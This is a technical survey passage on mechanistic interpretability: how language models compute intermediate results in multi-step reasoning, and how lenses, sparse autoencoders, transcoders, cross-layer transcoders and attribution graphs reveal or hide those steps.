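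Two changes to training support this account. Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on the isolated facts, presented as internal vectors instead of tokens, which substantially improved accuracy on the questions the model had gotten wrong. They also trained a *looped* model, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. It reached 97% accuracy when only the second step used an isolated fact and 84% when both steps did. As in back-patching, the bridge passes through layers that have already learned to retrieve facts.

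The experiment also shows that a result can be readable without helping the model answer. The second relation comes last, so the vector at the first relation is the same whichever second relation follows. The bridge is therefore just as easy to read when the model fails the question as when it answers correctly, and only the way later layers use it differs.

Some models may not take the second step at all. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years, said which other people were born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. No model reliably beat random guessing (33.3%), even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The facts were in the prompt, so this result doesn't directly apply to memorized facts, but it is a reason to check that a model can do the task before searching it for an intermediate result.

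### What the two halves of a network do

On ordinary text, the middle of a network seems to be where a model switches from building up features to predicting the next token. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Outside the first and last layers, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. From these and other experiments, the researchers proposed four stages:

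1. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. The layers up to about the middle build features from the context.
3. Later layers turn those features into predictions.
4. The last layers sharpen the prediction by removing features that are no longer needed.

Lad and colleagues caution that the stages overlap and that some kinds of token, such as those involved in recalling a fact, probably follow a different pattern. The stages describe averages over a million tokens of text, so they don't show at which layer a particular intermediate result appears.

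Later work found a similar change halfway through larger models. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured the relative change in what each later layer $l$ added to the residual stream:

$$\frac{\|\Delta_l - \bar{\Delta}_l\|}{\|\Delta_l\|}$$

Here $\Delta_l$ is layer $l$'s usual contribution and $\bar{\Delta}_l$ is its contribution when an earlier layer is skipped. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on the later layers' contributions, but it did change the prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and doesn't compute new results for later layers to use. They ran most of these tests on ten random maths problems.

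They also tested whether harder problems use more layers. If $e_l$ is the effect of layer $l$ on later computation, the *depth score* is the average layer number, weighted by effect:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

A model with an effect of 3 at layer 10 and 1 at layer 30 has a depth score of 15. In Csordás and colleagues' tests, the score didn't increase for questions with more steps or for harder maths problems. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same under-use of depth in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning, but calls for better-validated measures.

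The depth score is a poor way to locate one intermediate result because it averages over everything the network does. If 5% of the total effect moved 20 layers higher, the score would rise by only 1. Csordás and colleagues used 20 examples at each level of difficulty, so a shift of that size could easily go unnoticed.

In a more specific test, they replaced one token's vector at one layer with an uninformative average and checked whether the prediction changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens of a simple arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle of the network, and the tokens for later steps stopped mattering no later than the others. The result for a two-step question was less clear, but replacing vectors in the second half of the network again had little effect.

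Not all transformers show this fixed depth. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths problems used more layers for later steps.

### Shared features across languages

The middle layers of multilingual models hold features that are less tied to the input or output language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They then trained *cross-layer transcoders*, dictionaries that imitate a model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

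The researchers scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across the languages, from 0 for a single language to 1 for an equal share in each. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The pattern was the same for every mix of languages and in Llama 3.2 1B. In a model trained without English, the score peaked at layers 5 and 6.

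The model plausibly turns words in one language into shared concepts, works with these, and then chooses words in the output language. Changing a small set of language features in the final layers could switch the output language, which supports the last step.

These scores describe whole layers. A feature that is equally active in all five languages might represent a concept, but it could also encode something like sentence position. The study offers some evidence that timing depends on the input and the model. The tokenizer often splits Arabic words into small fragments, and much of the computation up to layer 3 goes into putting them back together. When the tokenizer leaves words whole, features at layer 0 sometimes already link them to their equivalents in other languages. The 4-layer models had no peak in the middle.

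### Intermediate results in Claude models

The most direct evidence about use comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study that Anthropic published in July 2026. Its main tool, the *Jacobian lens*, is a version of the logit lens that corrects for representational drift between layers. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers computed the average effect of a small change in the residual stream on the final layer $L$, at the same position and all later ones:

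$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a vector from layer $\ell$ by $W_U J_\ell$ scores each token by how strongly the vector pushes the model toward producing it, now or later. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the results were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Between about 38% and 92% of the depth, they included abstract concepts that were neither in the prompt nor about to be output. In the last few layers, they showed the next token instead.

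The lens might fail in early layers, so the researchers looked for the same boundary without it. They blended the embeddings of two country names in different proportions. In the early layers, the residual stream changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This makes it more likely that something changes in the model at that depth, but the researchers acknowledge that similar representations could exist earlier.

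To test use, they swapped one concept for another. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers. Let $V$ contain the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and let $c = V^{+}h$ be the amounts of each in the residual stream, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. The swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. A vector with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and nothing else in it changes. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step prompts, swaps like this gave the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

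In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept (such as "spider") took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer (such as "8"), by a median of about 17%. If the "spider" direction had worked because it already contained some of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The arithmetic prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" has two intermediate results, 21 and 42, and Opus 4.5 correctly completed it with 49. At the last token, all three numbers began rising in the lens's ranking about a third of the way through the network. 21 reached the top at around 71% of the depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model used the values at these depths.

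This seems to conflict with the finding that later arithmetic steps don't use more depth in Llama 3.1 8B. The conflict may come partly from what the experiments measured. Csordás and colleagues tested how deep into the network the input tokens still matter, and a model could copy all the numbers to the last token by the middle layers and then do the steps there in order. That wouldn't explain why the upper layers of Llama 3.1 70B hardly build on each other, so the models may also differ.

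### Why a readable result may not be in use

Reading the bridge from a layer shows only that the layer contains enough information to identify it. The embedding of "Dallas" also contains enough information to identify Texas, for any decoder that knows some geography. The more computation the decoder does itself, the less evidence its success provides about what the model has done.

Patchscopes can have this problem because the inserted vector passes through the remaining layers of the second run, and those layers might finish working out who performed "Imagine". The bridge could then appear readable at an earlier layer than where the model forms it in the original run. By contrast, the tuned lens learns to match the model's final output, and Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations* found that it tends to skip past intermediate results and show the answer.

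Even a result the model has certainly formed may play no part in the task. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage in Spanish and did one of four kinds of task. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the researchers asked which language the passage was in or asked for a famous author in that language. The swap had almost no effect when the model continued the passage or checked whether the text changed language partway through. The model must have used some information about Spanish to continue the passage, but the continuation didn't depend on the direction the lens was reading.

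Swapping or removing a result at a layer gives stronger evidence than reading it, because the answer changes only if later layers depend on what the researcher changed. A failed swap is harder to interpret. The 30% of swaps that failed on Sonnet 4.5 might involve prompts where the model doesn't use the intermediate concept or where the lens direction captures it poorly.

### How well the evidence fits the hypothesis

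The evidence makes Templeton and colleagues' timing explanation plausible, especially for open models. In these models, by the middle of the network, information about the bridge has typically started moving from the subject to the last token. The answer first becomes readable at the last token at 38% to 51% of the depth. A middle layer is therefore close to where the answer replaces the bridge. If the timing differs by a few layers between two prompts, an SAE at that layer could show an intermediate feature for one and an output feature for the other.

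On the Opus 4.5 arithmetic prompt, by contrast, the intermediate values reach the top of the ranking well after the middle of the network. They were already rising at the middle, so a middle-layer SAE might have found weak traces of them.

None of these studies reports the share of prompts whose bridge matters only outside the middle layers. Biran and colleagues report the first layer where the bridge is readable, but a bridge that becomes readable at 20% of the depth could still affect the answer at 50%. Measuring the share would require finding, for many prompts, the first and last layers at which changing the bridge changes the answer.

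The position varies between models, but not consistently with size. Biran and colleagues found the bridge at a later relative depth in Llama 3 70B than in Llama 3 8B, but at an earlier one in Llama 2 13B than in Llama 2 7B. Csordás and colleagues predicted each layer of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from each layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and the best matches were at the same relative depth. If that holds for bridges too, a researcher who moves to a larger model in the same family should start searching at the same relative depth rather than the same layer number.

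An SAE ranking could also be full of low-level features even at the right layer. Anthropic's researchers split their measured direction for each intermediate concept into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 two-step prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed. Because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, an SAE could account for most of the variance at the right layer and still represent the lens part badly. The researchers also found that only a small fraction of SAE features align with the lens directions, and that low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping dominate the rest.

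These studies didn't run the direct test, which would be a sweep over layers on prompts where a single-layer SAE analysis had found no intermediate step. The failed questions that Biran and colleagues collected are ones the model answered incorrectly, not ones where such an analysis found no intermediate step.

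## Following a computation across all layers

A sweep over layers might find a Dallas feature at layer 3, a Texas feature at layer 8 and an Austin feature at layer 20 without showing that one produced the next. All three could be separate responses to the word "Dallas". To trace the computation, a researcher needs a dictionary that describes what the layers do to features, not only which are present.

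### What SAEs at separate layers leave out

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network. Between the SAE at one layer and the SAE at the next there is an MLP block, and a typical SAE feature affects a very large number of its neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show what this does to attribution. Let $z$ be the activation of a feature below the MLP, $z'$ the activation of a feature above it, and $\mathbf{y}$ the activations of the MLP. The attribution from one to the other is

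$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial \mathbf{y}}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{y}}{\partial z}$$

The last factor depends on which neurons are active, and therefore on the rest of the prompt. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(D - 2E)$, where $D$ is a Dallas feature and $E$ is a feature for television series. When $D = 3$ and $E = 0$, the slope with respect to $D$ is 1 and the attribution is 3. If $E$ is 2 instead, the neuron is off and the attribution is 0. Neither attribution is enough to work out the rule, and an average over many prompts would be wrong for both cases.

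Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates some later feature on one prompt. An experiment on that prompt can't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without activating the later one.

### Transcoders

A *transcoder* avoids the problem by imitating the MLP block. It has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input and has to predict the MLP's output. If $\text{TC}(\mathbf{x})$ is its prediction, the training loss is

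$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \text{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

If transcoders stand in for the MLP blocks, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ and $e_j$ the encoder vector of feature $j$. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is the same on every prompt. In the example above, the later feature would have a fixed weight of 1 from the Dallas feature and −2 from the television feature. On the second prompt, the contributions are 3 and −4. They add up to −1, so the later feature stays off, and the same two weights also explain why it was on before.

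Attention heads carry contributions between tokens in a similar way, except that each contribution is also multiplied by the head's attention weight. To trace a computation backwards from one feature, Dunefsky and colleagues find the earlier features that contribute most to it, then do the same for each of those.

Transcoder features may also be less tied to single tokens than SAE features. The researchers tried to interpret 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP's inputs, at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. The sample is small and comes from one layer, but token detectors would be less likely to obscure an intermediate step in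 a dictionary that has fewer of them.

### Cross-layer transcoders

When several layers contribute to the same result, separate transcoders need a feature for it at each of those layers. A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) can represent it once, because its features can write to later layers as well as their own. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{m}^{\ell}$ the real output of that layer's MLP, the feature activations and the reconstructed output are

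$$\mathbf{f}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(\mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{m}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \mathbf{W}^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}^{k}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimizes the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{\mathbf{m}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{m}^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\|\mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,f^{\ell}_i\right)$$

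Here $\mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of one feature, and $c$ is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is closer to a count of active features than to a sum of their activations.

In the earlier example, layers 4, 6 and 8 write 1, 2 and 1 units of the bridge. Per-layer transcoders would need three bridge features, but one CLT feature at layer 4 could write all three parts. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, and the CLT reduced this path to features at layer 1. This makes the computation easier to follow, but the CLT can also merge steps that the model takes separately.

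### Building an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* shows how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the output. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. Replace each MLP block's output with the CLT's reconstruction.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values they have when the original model processes the prompt.
3. Add an error node wherever the reconstruction differs from the real MLP output, to make up the difference.
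4. Compute an edge from every token embedding, active feature and error node to each later feature and output logit that it affects.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.

After the third step, the activations and logits exactly match those of the original model on this prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

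Freezing the attention patterns and normalization makes the direct connections between features linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. For example, a Texas feature with edges of 3 from Dallas, 0.5 from "state" and 0.5 from an error node has a value of 4, and Dallas supplies 75% of it.

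For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges (or set negative ones to zero) and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose Texas gets 75% of its input from Dallas, "say Austin" gets 60% of its input from Texas and 10% directly from Dallas, and the logit for "Austin" gets 50% from "say Austin". The path through Texas has a strength of 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the path that skips Texas has a strength of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If there are no other paths, the influence of Dallas on the answer is 0.225 + 0.05 = 0.275.

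The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and leaves about one edge in 500. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default left 55 nodes, and a looser threshold left 236. A weak intermediate step could be among the removed nodes, so it helps to loosen the threshold before concluding that a step is absent.

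Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features that play the same role on the prompt. The right grouping isn't always obvious. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Instead, there are several "say during" features, each active in some of the contexts.

### The Dallas graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies this method to the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a CLT with 30 million features. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers label "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group together promote "say Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the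 model seems to use the two-step route and a more direct association at the same time.

The Dallas, "state" and "capital" groups are input features, and "say Austin" is an output feature. Texas is the intermediate feature, since the model gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The "say a capital" group is both an output feature and an intermediate feature, because it raises the probability of a category of words and the model also combines it with Texas to select one of those words.

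CLT features follow the usual order, with input features mostly in early layers and output features in late ones. In Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, the output features for one acronym were at layer 13 and above.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by inhibiting each group of features in the original model, setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened Texas and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not Texas. The answers changed accordingly. The model named other state capitals when Dallas was inhibited, and gave words that weren't capitals when "say a capital" was inhibited. Replacing the Texas features with California features made it answer "Sacramento".

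The interventions hold the activations below a chosen layer at values that follow from the graph's direct connections, so the effects on features below that layer have to match the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

### Features for an output word that serve as intermediate steps

A feature that represents a word the model will write looks like an output feature, but it can be an intermediate step towards other words. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a rhyming couplet and continued the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

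The researchers expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line. Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features then contributed to two later words:

- At the end of the line, they promoted "say rabbit" features, which produced the word itself.
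- Earlier in the line, they promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a different wording that led towards "habit". Changing the planned word had an effect only when they did it at the line break. In 25 random poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at that point made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases.

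The "rabbit" feature is clearly an intermediate step in producing the word "like", because the model computes it from the first line and uses it to choose a word other than "rabbit". But a logit lens would probably list "rabbit" among the tokens the feature promotes, so a researcher could classify it as an output feature. The "green" feature behaves like an input feature in other texts, where it is active on the word "green" itself. To classify such a feature, a researcher has to specify the position where it is active and the output token to explain.

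The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The CLT may lack features for some of the words, or the model may not always plan.

Arithmetic produces the same ambiguity. The model completes the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Features for "4 + 5" directly promote the output "9", but because the rest of the prompt indicates another step, they also activate features that use 9 to reach 27. These two effects on the answer 27 have opposite signs, so they could partly cancel in a ranking by total effect and hide the intermediate result.

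Researchers who label features from example texts can also mistake one kind of feature for the other. While studying sums such as 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. At first they thought it represented sums ending in 5, because a 5 often came next. It is actually an intermediate feature that later features use to compute the sum.

There is a mathematical reason to expect an intermediate step here. Suppose a feature receives a separate contribution from each of the two numbers, so that its value before the threshold is $p(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c$. Then

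$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't come directly from features for the two numbers. The model needs intermediate features, such as features for particular pairs of digits.

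### How often attribution graphs work

When reconstructions from the largest CLT replaced every MLP block in the 18-layer model, without error correction, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest ones. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the Dallas example, whose largest CLT had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model's.

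The graphs include error nodes, so they don't depend on the uncorrected replacement model being right. To check the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a good source of hypotheses, but those hypotheses still need to be tested.

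*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. They say this is hard to quantify, and the estimate depends on their own judgment of what counted as insight. The published examples all come from the successes. An uninformative graph is therefore normal, and it doesn't show that the model took no intermediate step on that prompt.

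Frozen attention explains some of the failures. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B". The graph traced the answer to features around the letter B in the question and to a "say B" feature. It omitted how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affects which option the attention heads select. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that they were crucial. Although the model had used an intermediate result, the original graph contained mostly input and output features, like the uninformative SAE rankings at the middle layer.

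In other failures, the dictionary doesn't cover the computation. When a request for malware was written with irregular capitalization, almost every node on the request was an error node, and the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

### Tracing the same question through neurons

Training a new dictionary may not be necessary. Arora and colleagues build graphs from the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons by using the MLP's output instead of the neuron activations just before the final projection. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons, but the projection then mixes the neurons together. In their tests, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs.

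On the subject-verb agreement test described earlier, they gave each selected circuit $C$ a *faithfulness* score, which compares it with the full model $M$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value with every neuron set to its average activation. If the difference is 5 for the full model, 4.6 for the circuit and 1 for the averaged model, faithfulness is 0.9. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the logit difference.

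Choosing the edges was harder than choosing the neurons. The circuit needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. Subject-verb agreement has no unstated intermediate item, so these scores don't directly show that neurons reveal intermediate steps.

For that, the researchers repeated the Dallas experiment in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as Anthropic's features. The table gives the layer of each neuron, counting from 0 to 31:

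| Group | Role in the Dallas question | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| State | Input | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Capital | Input | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Dallas | Input | 0, 5 |
| Texas | Intermediate | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | Intermediate and output | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Say Austin | Output | 30, 31, 31 |

The roles appear in roughly the expected order, but they don't separate cleanly by layer. Also, each neuron appears only at the layer where it writes to the residual stream. Someone examining only layer 16 neurons would find none for Texas, but a residual-stream SAE at that layer might still detect what the layer 6 neuron had written.

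The labels are less precise than they appear in the table. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas, so the second could already carry some information about the state. The researchers also knew Anthropic's groups when they chose the 23 neurons, which makes the match less surprising.

Interventions give better support. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas neurons led the model to name capitals of other states. Across 50 questions of this kind, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron at layer 23 could usually switch the top answer from the capital to the intermediate result, the state (such as "Texas").

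This repeats Anthropic's finding with a different model and different units, but the method isn't fully independent. Both ways of computing the graph freeze the attention patterns, so using neurons doesn't solve the problem with the multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues had found that CLTs did better than neurons, but they removed weak neuron activations before comparing the two. Arora and colleagues object that nobody had tested the tracing method with all the neurons left in.

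### Goodfire's replication

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested CLTs on a task whose mechanism was already partly known. GPT-2 small is given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which it should complete with a number greater than 11. An earlier study had found neurons that raise the probability of later years and lower that of earlier ones.

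The CLT had 589,824 features and reached a token accuracy of 59%, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's results. Many of the most influential features were relevant to the task, but the mechanism was less tidy than the earlier study suggested. The strongest feature for the answer "18", at layer 8, mainly promoted years above 60, largely regardless of the starting year. Another had an effect only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, which are usually wrong for this task.

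Two ways of labelling the layer-8 feature gave different results. In ordinary text it was most active before the larger years in a series, which suggested a comparison between years. Its direct effect on the logits looked more like a general preference for large numbers. Goodfire suggests that measuring each feature separately misses how the features interact. Goodfire also selected all the features from a single prompt, and averaging over several prompts might have removed some of the distracting ones.

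The replication supports the claim that researchers can use CLTs to find relevant features without starting from a hypothesis. It doesn't test whether they can find a bridge entity this way, because the task doesn't involve one.

### Training features to predict the next layer

Another way to connect layers is to train their dictionaries to match. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* does this one layer at a time, from the last layer back to the first. It measures how focused the resulting connections are by the share of a feature's total connection weight that goes to its five strongest targets in the next layer. In GPT-2 Large, this share averaged 55% for the paper's method, 34% for CLTs, 30% for per-layer transcoders and 23% for SAEs.

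The training objective rewards this kind of match, so the researchers don't treat these figures alone as evidence of interpretability. They could follow some features across several layers. One that responds to praise such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, while a feature about speech split in two. But they haven't yet traced a complete computation, and a feature that persists for four layers isn't the same as one that maps Dallas to Texas. For now, the method is better suited to tracking a known feature as it drifts than to finding a missing step.

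### Choosing between the methods

The choice depends on the question and on which dictionaries already exist:

| Method | What it requires | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer sweep | An SAE at every layer | Shows where a result is present and where it affects the answer | Doesn't show what produced it |
| Per-layer transcoders | A transcoder for every MLP block | Shows which layer computes a result | Long chains of near-identical features |
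| Cross-layer transcoder | One large dictionary for all layers | Short paths that are easier to read | Can merge separate steps |
| Neurons | No new dictionary | No reconstruction error | Hundreds of neurons to interpret per prompt |

A layer sweep is the most direct way to test whether a step missing from the middle layer appears in another layer. Neurons are a sensible starting point for finding out how an open model gets from Dallas to Texas, especially if the model already has automatic neuron descriptions, as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct does.

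A CLT is worth training when a team plans to study many prompts in the same model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours. With the same training compute, they found that CLTs matched or outperformed per-layer transcoders, depending on the measure. Per-layer transcoders are preferable when the order of the layers matters, for example to check whether the model computes Texas in the first or second half of its layers.

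None of these graphs is enough for a question like the multiple-choice one, where the answer depends on which token a head attends to. Activation patching on the attention heads' queries and keys is a better first step because it lets the attention pattern change.

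## How cross-layer transcoders can hide a step

A CLT covers every layer of a model, so an intermediate step can't fall between the layers a researcher examines. The step can still be missing from the graph, because an early feature can write the final result straight to a later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a small network. The researchers set its weights by hand, so they know which steps it takes.

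### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons, one for each way that an XOR can be true:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad u_4 = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

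Layer 1 has a single neuron, which is active only if both XORs are true:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4 - 1)$$

With the inputs (1, −1, 1, −1), both $u_1$ and $u_3$ are 1, so $z$ is 1. Changing $d$ to 1 makes the second XOR false, so only $u_1$ is 1 and $z$ is 0. The inputs affect $z$ only through the four $u$ values, so the $u$ values are a real intermediate step.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly, using eight features in layer 0 and none in layer 1. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four each activated in a case where one of the XORs is false. On average, about two features were active per input.

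In the CLT's circuit, the inputs produce the XOR values and, separately, the final answer, so the XOR values have no effect on the answer. But in the real network, cutting the connection between the two layers stops it from computing the answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network captured this dependence. The layer 1 transcoder read only the four $u$ values and was active only when the whole expression was true.

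### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

The CLT's sparsity penalty depends on each feature's activation and on the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. A simplified calculation for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) shows what this rewards. The CLT has to write a 1 for $u_1$, a 1 for $u_3$ and a 1 for $z$, and it could do so in several ways (all activations are 1, and so is the constant inside the tanh):

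| Arrangement | Active features | Penalty without tanh | Penalty with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true circuit, with one feature per value | 3 | 3 | 2.28 |
| One layer-0 feature for $u_1$ and $u_3$, one layer-1 feature for $z$ | 2 | √2 + 1 = 2.41 | 1.65 |
| One layer-0 feature that writes all three values | 1 | √3 = 1.73 | 0.94 |

The last arrangement has the lowest penalty and is the one that skips the step. Per-layer transcoders can't use it because their layer-0 features can't write to the output of layer 1.

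The advantage grows with the number of layers. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a total decoder length of √9 = 3, whereas nine separate features would have a combined length of 9. Instead of a penalty, some CLTs use *TopK*, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. In those CLTs, a feature can write to extra layers without any penalty.

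In this network, the shortcut needs hardly any more dictionary features than the two-step circuit, because only four inputs make the expression true. Shortcuts can be expected to need more in general, even if fewer are active at once. With ten XORs instead of two, 1,024 inputs would make the expression true, while the two-step circuit would need only 21 neurons. A CLT has much less capacity to memorize inputs this way in a large model, which is why the researchers acknowledge that their example may not be representative.

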